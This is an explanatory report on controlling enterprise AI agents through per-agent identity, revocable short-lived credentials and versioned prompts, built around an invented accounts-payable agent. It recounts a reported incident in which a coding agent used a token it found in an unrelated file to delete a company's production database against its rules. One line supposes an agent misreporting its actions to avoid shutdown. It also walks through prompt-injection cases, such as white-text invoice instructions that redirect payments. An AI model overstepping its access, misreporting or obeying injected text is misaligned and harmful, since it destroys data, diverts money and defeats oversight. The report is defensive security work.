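# Per-agent identity, revocable credentials and versioned prompts as controls for enterprise AI agents

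## What an enterprise AI agent can do and how it goes wrong

An enterprise AI agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that other software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions in a company's systems. Companies let agents read mail, query databases, change records and move money. An agent with this access can do serious damage if it makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates it or an update changes its behavior.

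Three controls limit the damage. The company gives each agent its own credentials (the keys, certificates or tokens that prove who it is or what it may do) and can revoke them. It treats text from outside as data, not instructions. It also puts the agent's standing instructions and model version under change control, so any change to them requires a record, a test and an approval.

### How an agent works

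A run starts with a request from a user or with an automatic trigger, such as a new email. Then:

1. The software puts together a prompt. It contains the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user or document text), a description of each available tool, and the request.
2. The model generates a response. This is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and the values to use, for instance "look up purchase order 4471".
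3. The software carries out the tool call and collects the result: a database row, the text of an email, an error.
4. The software adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model generates a message with no tool call in it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. It requests an operation, and either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers perform it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, followed by the latest call and its result, and an agent may make hundreds of calls before it finishes one user's request. When the prompt gets too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version.

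A model receives all its input as one sequence. Programmers attach a role to each message, and OpenAI's interface ranks these roles from system through developer and user down to assistant. But the server then combines the messages into a single prompt and converts it into tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text. Training makes a model likely to give the operator's text more weight than a supplier's, but this can fail. A database engine can keep a command strictly separate from the values in it. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no such separation and only ever predicts the next token.

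A model can generate a request to pay €48,000 into an account, but the payment goes through only if the surrounding software presents a credential that the payment service accepts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a company should treat the model's output as a proposal, which the surrounding system must allow or refuse. An enforcement point is software outside the model that makes this decision for each tool call.

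*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between which tools an agent has and whether it may make a particular call with particular values. For example, an agent may need a tool that changes payout accounts. A check on the format of the request will pass any well-formed account number, including one that belongs to a thief.

### An accounts-payable agent

Take an invented company, a maker of pumps with a few hundred suppliers. The suppliers email their invoices to a mailbox. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and queues a payment, which goes out with the day's bank run. It has six tools:

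- **Read the invoice mailbox.** The messages hold prices, contracts and bank details that a leak would expose. Anyone who knows the address can also put text in front of the model.
- **Look up purchase orders and delivery records.** The agent cannot change them, but they show what the company buys, from whom and at what price.
- **Edit supplier records.** A wrong bank account here diverts every later payment to that supplier.
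- **Enter invoices in the ledger.** Duplicates and wrong amounts distort the accounts, and staff may find them only at the end of the quarter.
- **Queue payments.** The money leaves the company, and getting it back may be slow or impossible.
- **Email suppliers.** The agent can send out confidential data, or make promises in the company's name.

An agent's reach, which security engineers often call its blast radius, is everything it could do with the access it has. Combinations of tools matter more than single tools. An agent that can both read and send mail can send contracts out of the company, and Surapani and colleagues list this combination of permitted reading and a way to transmit as a separate threat. Similarly, an agent that can edit a bank account and queue a payment can steal money.

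Similar products exist, but they can do less than the pump maker's agent. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox, extracts data from PDF invoices, identifies the vendor and drafts a purchase invoice. It does not match purchase orders. It is also used with several precautions, none of which the pump maker has taken. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent only creates drafts, which a person must approve. If it sets up a new vendor, it leaves the record blocked so that staff can first confirm the bank account, usually by phoning the vendor's finance department. Microsoft also recommends keeping the mailbox address from vendors, so that an employee sees each invoice before the agent does.

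### Where the harm comes from

The simplest way an agent causes harm is by making a mistake. It might confuse two suppliers with similar names and pay Harlow Steel for an invoice from Harlow Seals. Microsoft warns customers that its own agent's vendor matches can be inaccurate. Vague instructions make such errors more likely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, identifies ambiguous or poorly defined tasks as a common reason agents misinterpret what people want.

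Manipulation by outside text requires an attacker, but the attacker needs very little access. Outside text is any text the agent reads that neither its operator nor its authorised user wrote as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give, and it is called indirect when it arrives in a document, an email or a tool result. At the pump maker, an invoice includes a line in white type on a white page saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account must go into the record before payment. The agent edits the record, even though whoever wrote the line had no password and touched no code. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

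This problem is hard to fix. David C's title compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a box on a web page. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find an equivalent for language models. Developers can mark outside text and train models to discount any instructions in it, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but still possible.

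An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use them without going through the model. For example, an outsider could find the pump maker's payment token in a log file and call the payment service from a laptop abroad. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the replay of a copied credential from another place as a separate threat from manipulation of the agent. The system prompt cannot prevent this attack, because no model reads the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners trace such thefts to keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly.

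An update can also change an agent's behaviour without any attacker being involved. If someone tidies the pump maker's system prompt and drops the sentence about holding invoices that exceed the purchase order, the agent can begin to pay overcharges it used to flag. A new model version can have the same effect even if the prompt stays the same. Surapani and colleagues add a case that is easier to miss, in which a tool server changes its descriptions or someone connects another tool, and the agent can then do more than before although nobody has deployed any code.

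A fifth source is an agent that knowingly exceeds its task, for instance by misreporting its actions to avoid being shut down. This raises separate problems because such an agent may work against the controls.

### Least privilege

The main principle for limiting an agent's reach is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

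For the pump maker, least privilege means reviewing each of the agent's tools separately. The agent needs to read purchase orders but not write them. It rarely needs to change a supplier's bank account, so the company can remove that field from the tool and have a clerk confirm and make changes by phone. The agent still needs the payment queue, but an enforcement point can cap the amount and reject payments to any account not already on the supplier's record.

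Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply just as directly to agents. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object and to identify the source of each request reliably. It also calls for skepticism about any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to authorise an action. The pump maker applies this principle if it lets the agent propose a new bank account and has a clerk confirm it.

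Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A payroll program does the same things every month, so somebody can list them, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that different routes to one goal may call for different permissions, and that the plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority. Invoice processing is fairly easy because the work repeats. A brief like "help the finance team" is hard because it is so broad, and it is tempting to grant the agent every permission.

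### The confused deputy

Even an agent whose permissions have been cut back keeps some authority that other people lack, and they may get the agent to use it for them. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes the case behind the name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and to let it save them, the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

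The access check worked as designed. The operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, and the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file even though the customer was not. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so a customer without rights to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

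The invoice with the white type has the same structure. Its sender cannot edit the pump maker's supplier records, but the agent can, and the records system checks only the agent's credential. The request may also come from a legitimate user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent that does for everyone's salary. Such misuse is also harder to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an attacker uses a procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

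David C argues that a language model, unlike a compiler, is "inherently confusable". Programmers can rewrite a compiler to specify whose authority it is using for each write. A model receives the operator's instructions and the supplier's text as one sequence, and the resulting tool call carries no reliable record of which of them produced it. The decision to allow the call therefore has to rest on facts that the model's output cannot alter, such as a list of verified accounts that staff maintain. Zhou and Zhang offer a workable rule that information an agent picks up during a task may inform a decision but does not authorise it. For example, an agent can take the amount due from an invoice, but the invoice cannot authorise a change to the account that receives the money.

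### Which control answers which harm

Revocation means withdrawing a credential or grant before it expires. A release is one recorded combination of system prompt, model version, tool definitions and permissions that the company approves and deploys together.

| Source of harm | What makes it less likely | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Testing each release before use | Narrow permissions on the agent's own credentials |
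| Manipulation by outside text | Treating outside text as data | Narrow permissions; revocation |
| Theft of credentials | Short-lived credentials, kept out of prompts and logs | Revocation; narrow permissions |
| Changed behaviour after an update | Change control over prompts and model versions | Return to the previous release; narrow permissions |

Narrow permissions appear in every row because a payment limit applies whatever caused the bad payment. To have narrow permissions, the agent needs its own account. If it shares an account with three other programs, or uses the login of the clerk who set it up, the company cannot narrow or withdraw its access without also restricting the others, and the ledger will not show which of them queued the payment.

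## Registering each agent under its own identity

Suppose the pump maker's agent uses the login of Maria, the accounts clerk who set it up. The ledger shows Maria entering 90 invoices between 2 and 3 a.m. If one of the payments went to a thief, the auditor cannot tell from the ledger whether Maria or the agent queued it.

Agents commonly run under a person's login. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents both their personal and work logins. Developers also install agents on their own machines, where the agents run with the developer's account and access. Both habits undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who authorised a transaction. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* adds that a company can't give an agent with a borrowed login less access than the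 employee has, so if the employee can open the payroll files, the agent can too.

A service account belongs to software rather than a person, so it at least keeps the agent's actions separate from Maria's. But Kalyanasundaram points out that service accounts suit stable links between machines and come with no designated owner or expiry date. They are also easy to share. If three other programs use the same account, staff may hesitate to stop a faulty agent by changing the password, because that would break the other programs too.

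### Impersonating a user, acting alone and acting for a user

A principal is any person, service or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. An agent without its own identity can only impersonate somebody. Once it has its own identity, it can act independently or for a user under delegation. In delegation, one principal lets another act for it within limits, and both remain identifiable.

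| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | Who appears in the log | Effect of cutting off the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a user | All of the user's | The user | The user loses access too |
| Acting independently | The agent's own | The agent | Only the agent stops |
| Acting for a user | The part of the user's permissions that the user passed on | Both | The agent stops and the user carries on |

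Logs often record an AI agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). The paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends replacing this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent's access token identifies both the user and the agent. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that lets its holder perform stated operations on a stated service. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for granting such access, one field in the token can identify the user and another, called "act" for actor, can identify the agent. An authorisation server can issue a token like this in exchange for the user's own, and the service that receives it can then check and log both identities.

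The pump maker's agent needs two of the three arrangements. When an invoice arrives at night, no user has made a request, so the agent acts independently, with its own narrow permissions. When Maria asks it what discount Harlow Seals offers, it should act on her behalf, and the purchasing system should check what she may see. Under Kalyanasundaram's rule for this case, delegation can narrow a user's authority but never widen it. That rule would stop the employee in the last section who asked an agent for everyone's salary, because the request would reach the personnel database under the employee's identity. The rule works only if the software picks the right arrangement for each request, because the agent becomes a confused deputy again if its own credential is used to answer Maria.

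South also describes situations that the standards handle badly. An agent in a team's chat channel may serve five people with five sets of permissions, and no popular protocol supports that. An agent that operates a web browser works through the user's session, so the website can hardly distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has a less obvious gap. An agent authenticates to a tool server, which must then log in to the ledger or the sales database, and MCP has not fully standardised this second login. If the server uses one account for all its callers, the ledger records only the server, even if the agent identified itself to the server correctly.

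### What goes into the register

A company starting a register has to find the agents it already runs. Bills from model providers, lists of issued keys and the software on staff laptops are reasonable places to look. Plugins are the hardest to find, since Kalyanasundaram notes that many have broad permissions but no identity that the company's access system can see. Each agent then gets an entry, and the pump maker's might look like this:

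| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | payables-agent-1 |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders; queue payments up to €10,000 |
| Accountable person | Head of accounts payable |
| Technical owner | An engineer in the finance systems team |
| Permitted tools | Read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders, enter invoices, queue payments |
| Release | Number 14 |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 |
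| Retirement | When the new ledger goes live, or if nobody takes over from the accountable person |

Kalyanasundaram treats two of these fields as required, the unique identifier and the owner who is liable for what the agent does. The owner can be a team, but a named person is safer because a team can lose interest in an agent without anybody noticing. The person also has to understand the agent's work. For an agent that pays invoices, that means someone like the head of accounts payable, who can tell whether it should still be paying them, rather than an engineer who can tell only whether it is running.

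The review date exists because access that was reasonable at launch may not stay so. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which this contributed to the compromise of a procurement agent. The organisation gave the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and evaluated its permissions only when first deploying it. Other agents came to rely on its output. An attacker then got in through a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherited all of the agent's privileges. A reviewer would check whether the agent still needs each tool and still has an owner, and would reduce its access if not.

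A register soon goes out of date if nothing enforces it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from the register, and periodically comparing the register with the agents actually running. The comparison can reveal unregistered agents, as well as registered agents that stopped running months ago but still have working accounts that an intruder could use.

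Automatic registration can give agents identifiers without identifying who is responsible for them. South criticises Dynamic Client Registration, a method MCP adopted so that any program could register itself with a server and receive credentials. If the registration page is open to the public, the server collects many anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation, so its operator has no one to contact when one causes problems.

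It is unclear how many companies keep such a register. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) repeats industry figures that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the fixed strings that programs use in place of passwords. Both that paper and Kalyanasundaram cite a ratio of 144 non-human identities to each human one. These figures are weak evidence. Many such reports come from companies that sell identity products, which benefit when the problem looks large. The ratio counts service accounts and keys of every kind, so it shows little about agents. Survey respondents can also only guess how many agents their company has failed to register.

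### Design, deployment or running instance

The word "agent" can mean a design, a deployment of that design for a particular job, or one running copy. If the pump maker uses its payables design in Germany and Spain, and runs 20 copies in each country at the end of the month, it could register one identity for the design, two for the deployments, or 40 for the running copies.

Registering a single identity for the design takes the least work, but the Spanish agent could then pay German suppliers, and an error in Spain would force the company to stop both agents. With one identity per country, each agent can have its own limits and accountable manager, and can be stopped separately. The company still cannot tell from the log which of the 20 Spanish copies made a given payment. If each of the 40 copies had its own identity, the company could tell, and could stop one faulty copy while the rest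 kept working. However, copies may run for only minutes, so nobody could review each one, and every connected system would fill up with accounts for copies that no longer exist.

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. A company can reasonably do both. It can register each deployment with its owner, permissions and review date, and have its infrastructure issue each running copy a temporary identity linked to the deployment. Otsuka and colleagues observe that these temporary identities can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one configuration without anyone enrolling them individually.

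Updates raise a similar question, because Otsuka and colleagues place an agent's identity partly in its system prompt and tools, both of which can change. If every edit to the prompt created a new agent, the company would have to grant all the permissions again each time. But an approved identity could become attached to an agent that behaves quite differently if the register didn't record edits. It is simpler to keep the identifier fixed and record the current release beside it. South similarly proposes adding the model, its provider and its version to the agent's identity, so that a service can consider them when deciding what to allow.

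### How a running program proves what it is

A running copy needs some way to prove its identity, preferably without a password or key that somebody could copy from a configuration file. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving identities to workloads, meaning running programs, and SPIRE is software that issues them. It works roughly as follows:

1. An administrator records what a genuine payables agent looks like: which software image it runs from, under which system account and on which servers.
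2. When a copy starts, it asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. It does not present a password.
3. The component asks the operating system about the process that made the request and compares the answer with the administrator's record. This check is called attestation.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a signed document with the workload's name in it, either a certificate or a token. The document is short-lived, and SPIRE replaces it automatically.
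5. The agent presents the document to the payment service, which checks the signature. With certificates, the agent can check the service in the same way.

Someone who copies the certificate and its private key can use them only for a short time, and a program on a laptop abroad cannot get new ones because it fails the third step.

Otsuka and colleagues stress that the method authenticates the container a program runs in and does not guarantee what the program will do next. An agent that has just read the invoice with the white type still holds a valid certificate. Kalyanasundaram objects that the certificate identifies the service but not the person it is acting for, so a company has to combine it with delegation tokens. South adds that attestation depends on controlling the machines. A supplier cannot see into the pump maker's servers, so it has no direct way to check what runs there.

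### Creating and removing accounts

The agent also needs an account or a set of permissions in the ledger, the purchasing system and the payment service. Many companies already manage employees' accounts with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard protocol that lets a central directory create accounts in other systems when somebody joins, update them, and delete them when the person leaves. SCIM does not check who is logging in or decide what they may do, so it complements SPIFFE and OAuth.

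Kalyanasundaram suggests adding fields to SCIM records for an agent's model version, trust tier and liable owner. The directory can then list every agent a team owns, which is useful when a manager resigns. South describes an experimental draft that goes further by making agents their own type of record, with owners and group memberships. South also advises against tying an agent's lifecycle to a single employee's. If the directory tied the payables agent to Maria's account, her departure could either stop the payments or leave nobody responsible for the agent.

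Retiring an agent requires more than revoking its credentials. South warns that the agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems after revocation, and that somebody could later revive them. The directory should therefore send every connected system a SCIM delete message, which removes the agent's record. Kalyanasundaram would also remove any sub-agents and delegations that derive from the agent. An old ledger that does not support SCIM will not receive the message, so the register should list the accounts that staff have to close by hand.

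### What Microsoft's directory records

Microsoft Entra is the directory that many companies use for employees' logins, and Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. A blueprint describes a kind of agent, and the company creates identities from it for the individual agents it deploys. Agents built on Microsoft's own platforms can receive an identity automatically, according to Microsoft, but companies still have to find their other agents.

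Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* divides responsibility much as the pump maker's register does. Owners are technical administrators, and sponsors are accountable on the business side for the agent's purpose, lifecycle and access reviews. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every agent identity and blueprint. Owners are optional and can be software accounts. Automated workflows can update the sponsor or deactivate the agent.

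Agents made from the same blueprint have separate identities but share credentials. Microsoft places the credentials on the blueprint, and each agent uses them whenever it requests an access token, so a thief who obtained the blueprint's secret or certificate could request tokens for any of those agents. Agents can also inherit permissions from the blueprint. According to Semperis, a security company, disabling a blueprint disables every agent identity made from it. The pump maker would do well to give an agent that moves money its own blueprint.

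Microsoft bundles additional permissions into access packages, which an agent can request itself or through its owner or sponsor. A person should approve these requests, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Deleting an agent identity starts an automated clean-up, but Microsoft also offers soft deletion, which generally lets an administrator restore the record for a while.

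Even when a company has registered an agent correctly, an investigator could mistake it for a person from the activity logs alone. In the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and other Microsoft data, an agent identity appears as an application. Some agents have their own user accounts, which appear as users. Microsoft tells customers to join these logs with the sign-in logs to find out which entries belong to agents.

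### The NIST project

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), begins a US government effort to show companies how to do all this with existing standards. The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The planned project covers agents inside an enterprise, such as assistants for office staff, security tools and agents that write and deploy software. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions.

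Booth and colleagues devote most of the paper to questions, such as what data an agent's identity must include, whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They also ask how a company can establish least privilege when it cannot fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to bind an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions. Their candidate standards include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect for login, SPIFFE, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control, which represents access policies as a graph of users, objects and attributes.

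Comments closed on 2 April 2026. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November. The main results so far are two publications. In a blog post that draws on the comments, NIST warns against shared logins, long-lived keys, broad access, agents on local user accounts and excessive reliance on human approval. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the concept paper uses "AI" instead of "SI", which stands for "Super Intelligence"), announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. In November 2026 the page still listed a draft project description among future steps. A company that registers its agents now has NIST's general identity guidelines and a list of promising standards, but no tested NIST design to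 copy.

### Ordinary software or a new category

People who work on identity disagree about whether agents fit existing systems. Kalyanasundaram, who works at the software company WSO2, argues for extending current standards and inventing something new only when they cannot meet a requirement. NIST's blog post likewise describes many of the problems with agents' credentials as problems that identity management has had for decades. Otsuka and colleagues want to design agent identity from first principles. They argue that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. They add that anyone with the model's weights can run many copies of it, and that by default an agent keeps no memory between sessions, which leaves nothing stable for an identity to attach to. A commenter on NIST's post similarly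 objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not how it uses that access.

Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity as the continuing relationship between what the agent is declared to be and what people observe it doing. No certificate could establish that relationship. But an employee's badge doesn't guarantee good conduct either, and companies rely on spending limits, supervision and records for that. The pump maker needs its agent's identity only to know which agent queued a payment and on whose authority, and to stop that agent alone. Existing standards can do this inside one company, where SPIRE deals with the copying problem by identifying each running process.

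South finds existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that works within one organisation while its user waits, but they may be inadequate when the agent works across organisations, keeps working for hours after the user has left, or serves several people at once. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard can verify a chain in which one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third.

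The two sides are closer on what a directory should hold. Kalyanasundaram opposes new machinery but wants agents to be principals in their own right, with their own type of record. So do many respondents to a separate NIST request about agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among them, and reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these respondents sell identity services and would profit from a new category. Still, a separate record type takes little work to add, and it gives the company fields for the sponsor, release and review date that an ordinary service account often lacks.

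## Issuing narrow, short-lived credentials

Registration gives the pump maker's agent an identity, but the agent still needs credentials that the mailbox, the ledger and the payment service will accept. The quickest option is to paste an API key with full access and no expiry date into a configuration file, but anyone who copied the file could then do everything the service offers, possibly for years. It is much safer to issue a token that permits a few operations at one service, works only for that agent and expires within minutes.

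### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. By his account, it ran into credentials that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

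The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for every operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the same volume.

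The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars whose bookings had vanished. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

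Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable to the customer. Customers could already undo deletions made through Railway's dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway already knew about this difference. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained it to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

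Crane writes that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token effectively gave administrator access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. A token limited to staging should have protected the production volume. But these limits control only where a token works, not what it can do there. The only finer permissions Abdelwahab lists are for third-party apps, so PocketOS had no obvious way to make a token just for managing domains.

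The agent also had written rules against destructive actions in Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project settings. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model generated a list of the rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, but the deletion supports Crane's conclusion that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

The delay makes an accidental deletion recoverable, but a broad token still allows data to be leaked or settings to be changed. Railway now also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, which are never stored on disk. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access. In November 2026, however, the set-up example for coding agents on Railway's website still ended with the agent "signed in as you".

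### One delegated payment, step by step

Suppose Maria, the accounts clerk, asks the pump maker's agent to pay a €4,800 invoice from Harlow Seals today instead of on its due date. This is delegation, so the agent needs a token that identifies both of them. OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 standard also known as RFC 8693, defines how to obtain one:

1. Maria signs in through the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. It issues a signed token that identifies her to the agent's software.
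2. The model generates a tool call to queue the payment.
3. The software around the model sends two proofs to the company's token service: Maria's token, and the short-lived identity document that the running copy of the agent received at start-up. It also specifies the service it wants to call and the operation it wants to perform.
4. The token service verifies both proofs. It checks that Maria may queue payments, that this agent may act for her, and that the agent's own permissions cover the operation. It then issues a new token that grants no more than all of these allow.
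5. The software sends the payment request to the payment service with the new token attached.
6. The payment service checks the token, the amount and the bank account, queues the payment and logs both Maria and the agent.

The model never sees a token at any step.

RFC 8693 standardises the request and the reply but leaves the decisions in step 4 to the company. A token service that copied all of Maria's permissions into the new token would still conform. The standard also makes the agent's proof of identity optional. If the software leaves it out, the new token may identify only Maria, in which case the agent is again impersonating her.

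If the agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, a second exchange can produce a token that lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the first agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, services base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as informational. The full list helps investigators, but it does not by itself stop a sub-agent from receiving too much access.

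### What the token contains

The token from step 4 is a short signed document. Its fields might look like this:

| Field | Sample value | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The pump maker's token service | An outsider making up a token |
| Subject (`sub`) | Maria | The agent using its own wider permissions to serve her |
| Actor (`act`) | payables-agent-1, copy 7 | The agent's payment appearing in the log as Maria's own |
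| Audience (`aud`) | Payment service | Someone presenting the token to the ledger or mailbox |
| Scope (`scope`) | payments:queue | Changing a bank account or cancelling other payments |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:05, five minutes after issue | A thief using a copy found in last week's logs |
| Key binding (`cnf`) | Fingerprint of copy 7's certificate | A thief using the token from another machine |
| Token ID (`jti`) | 8c41-07 | Somebody submitting a single-use token twice |

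The signature covers every field, so nobody can change Maria's name or the expiry time without the payment service detecting it. But each field protects the company only if the service checks it. A payment service that verifies the signature but doesn't check the audience field will accept a genuine token meant for the mailbox.

A token's scope, the set of operations and resources it permits, is often its weakest field because it is too coarse. A scope of "queue payments", for example, does not specify a supplier or an amount. Zhou and Zhang describe how restrictions get lost this way. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system records that correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the content or recipient. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver the summary to Bob. To detect such failures,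 Zhou and Zhang propose testing whether the approved policy allows every effect that the credentials and checks allow in practice.

With Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, a token can specify the amount and the payee. The pump maker instead relies on the payment service to apply its own payment cap and account check, whatever the token permits.

An agent with five-minute tokens depends on the token service all day, and its payments stop if that service goes down. Tokens that last a day would let payments continue through the outage, but a thief could also use a stolen token for up to a day.

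### One service and one holder

Without an audience restriction, any service that receives a token can reuse it elsewhere. Suppose the pump maker's agent sends an outside firm's currency converter the same general-purpose token it uses for payments. An attacker who has broken into the converter can copy the token and use it to queue payments.

RFC 8707, an OAuth extension called Resource Indicators, lets the agent's software request a token for a specific service by identifying that service in a `resource` parameter. The token service records the identifier in the token's audience field, and every other service should then refuse the token. If the converter needs to call another service in turn, it has to obtain a separate token.

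A thief can still take a payment token to the payment service itself. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, much like cash. There are two common ways to tie a token to its rightful holder, and both use a private key that stays with the agent's software:

- **Mutual TLS.** In an ordinary encrypted web connection only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains the certificate's fingerprint, and the service checks that the fingerprint and the connection match.
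- **DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession).** The agent's software creates a key pair and signs a small proof for each request. The proof covers the method, the address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature against the key recorded in the token, so a copied proof is useless for a different request.

Mutual TLS works well when the company already issues certificates to its running programs, as the pump maker does. DPoP is easier to use when requests pass through intermediaries that end one encrypted connection and start another.

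Either method would stop a thief who found only the token in a log file, but not an attacker who also obtained the private key. A bound token might not have protected PocketOS, for example, if the key had been in the same file as the token. Neither method stops an attacker who manipulates the agent into making the request itself, because the agent's software then signs the request as usual.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

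An agent that gives a sub-agent a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs. It can request a narrower token from the token service, or use a kind of token that any holder can restrict on its own.

Birgisson and colleagues introduced one such design, the macaroon, in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The payment service holds a secret key K and issues the agent a token with the code s₀. The agent then adds two restrictions before passing it on:

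```
s₀ = HMAC(K,  "queue payments")
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only to Harlow Seals")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €5,000")
```

The sub-agent receives the three pieces of text and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add another restriction by using s₂ as the next key. It would need s₁ to remove the €5,000 limit, and it cannot calculate s₁ from s₂. The payment service has K, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the final code with the one it received, and check that the payment satisfies each restriction.

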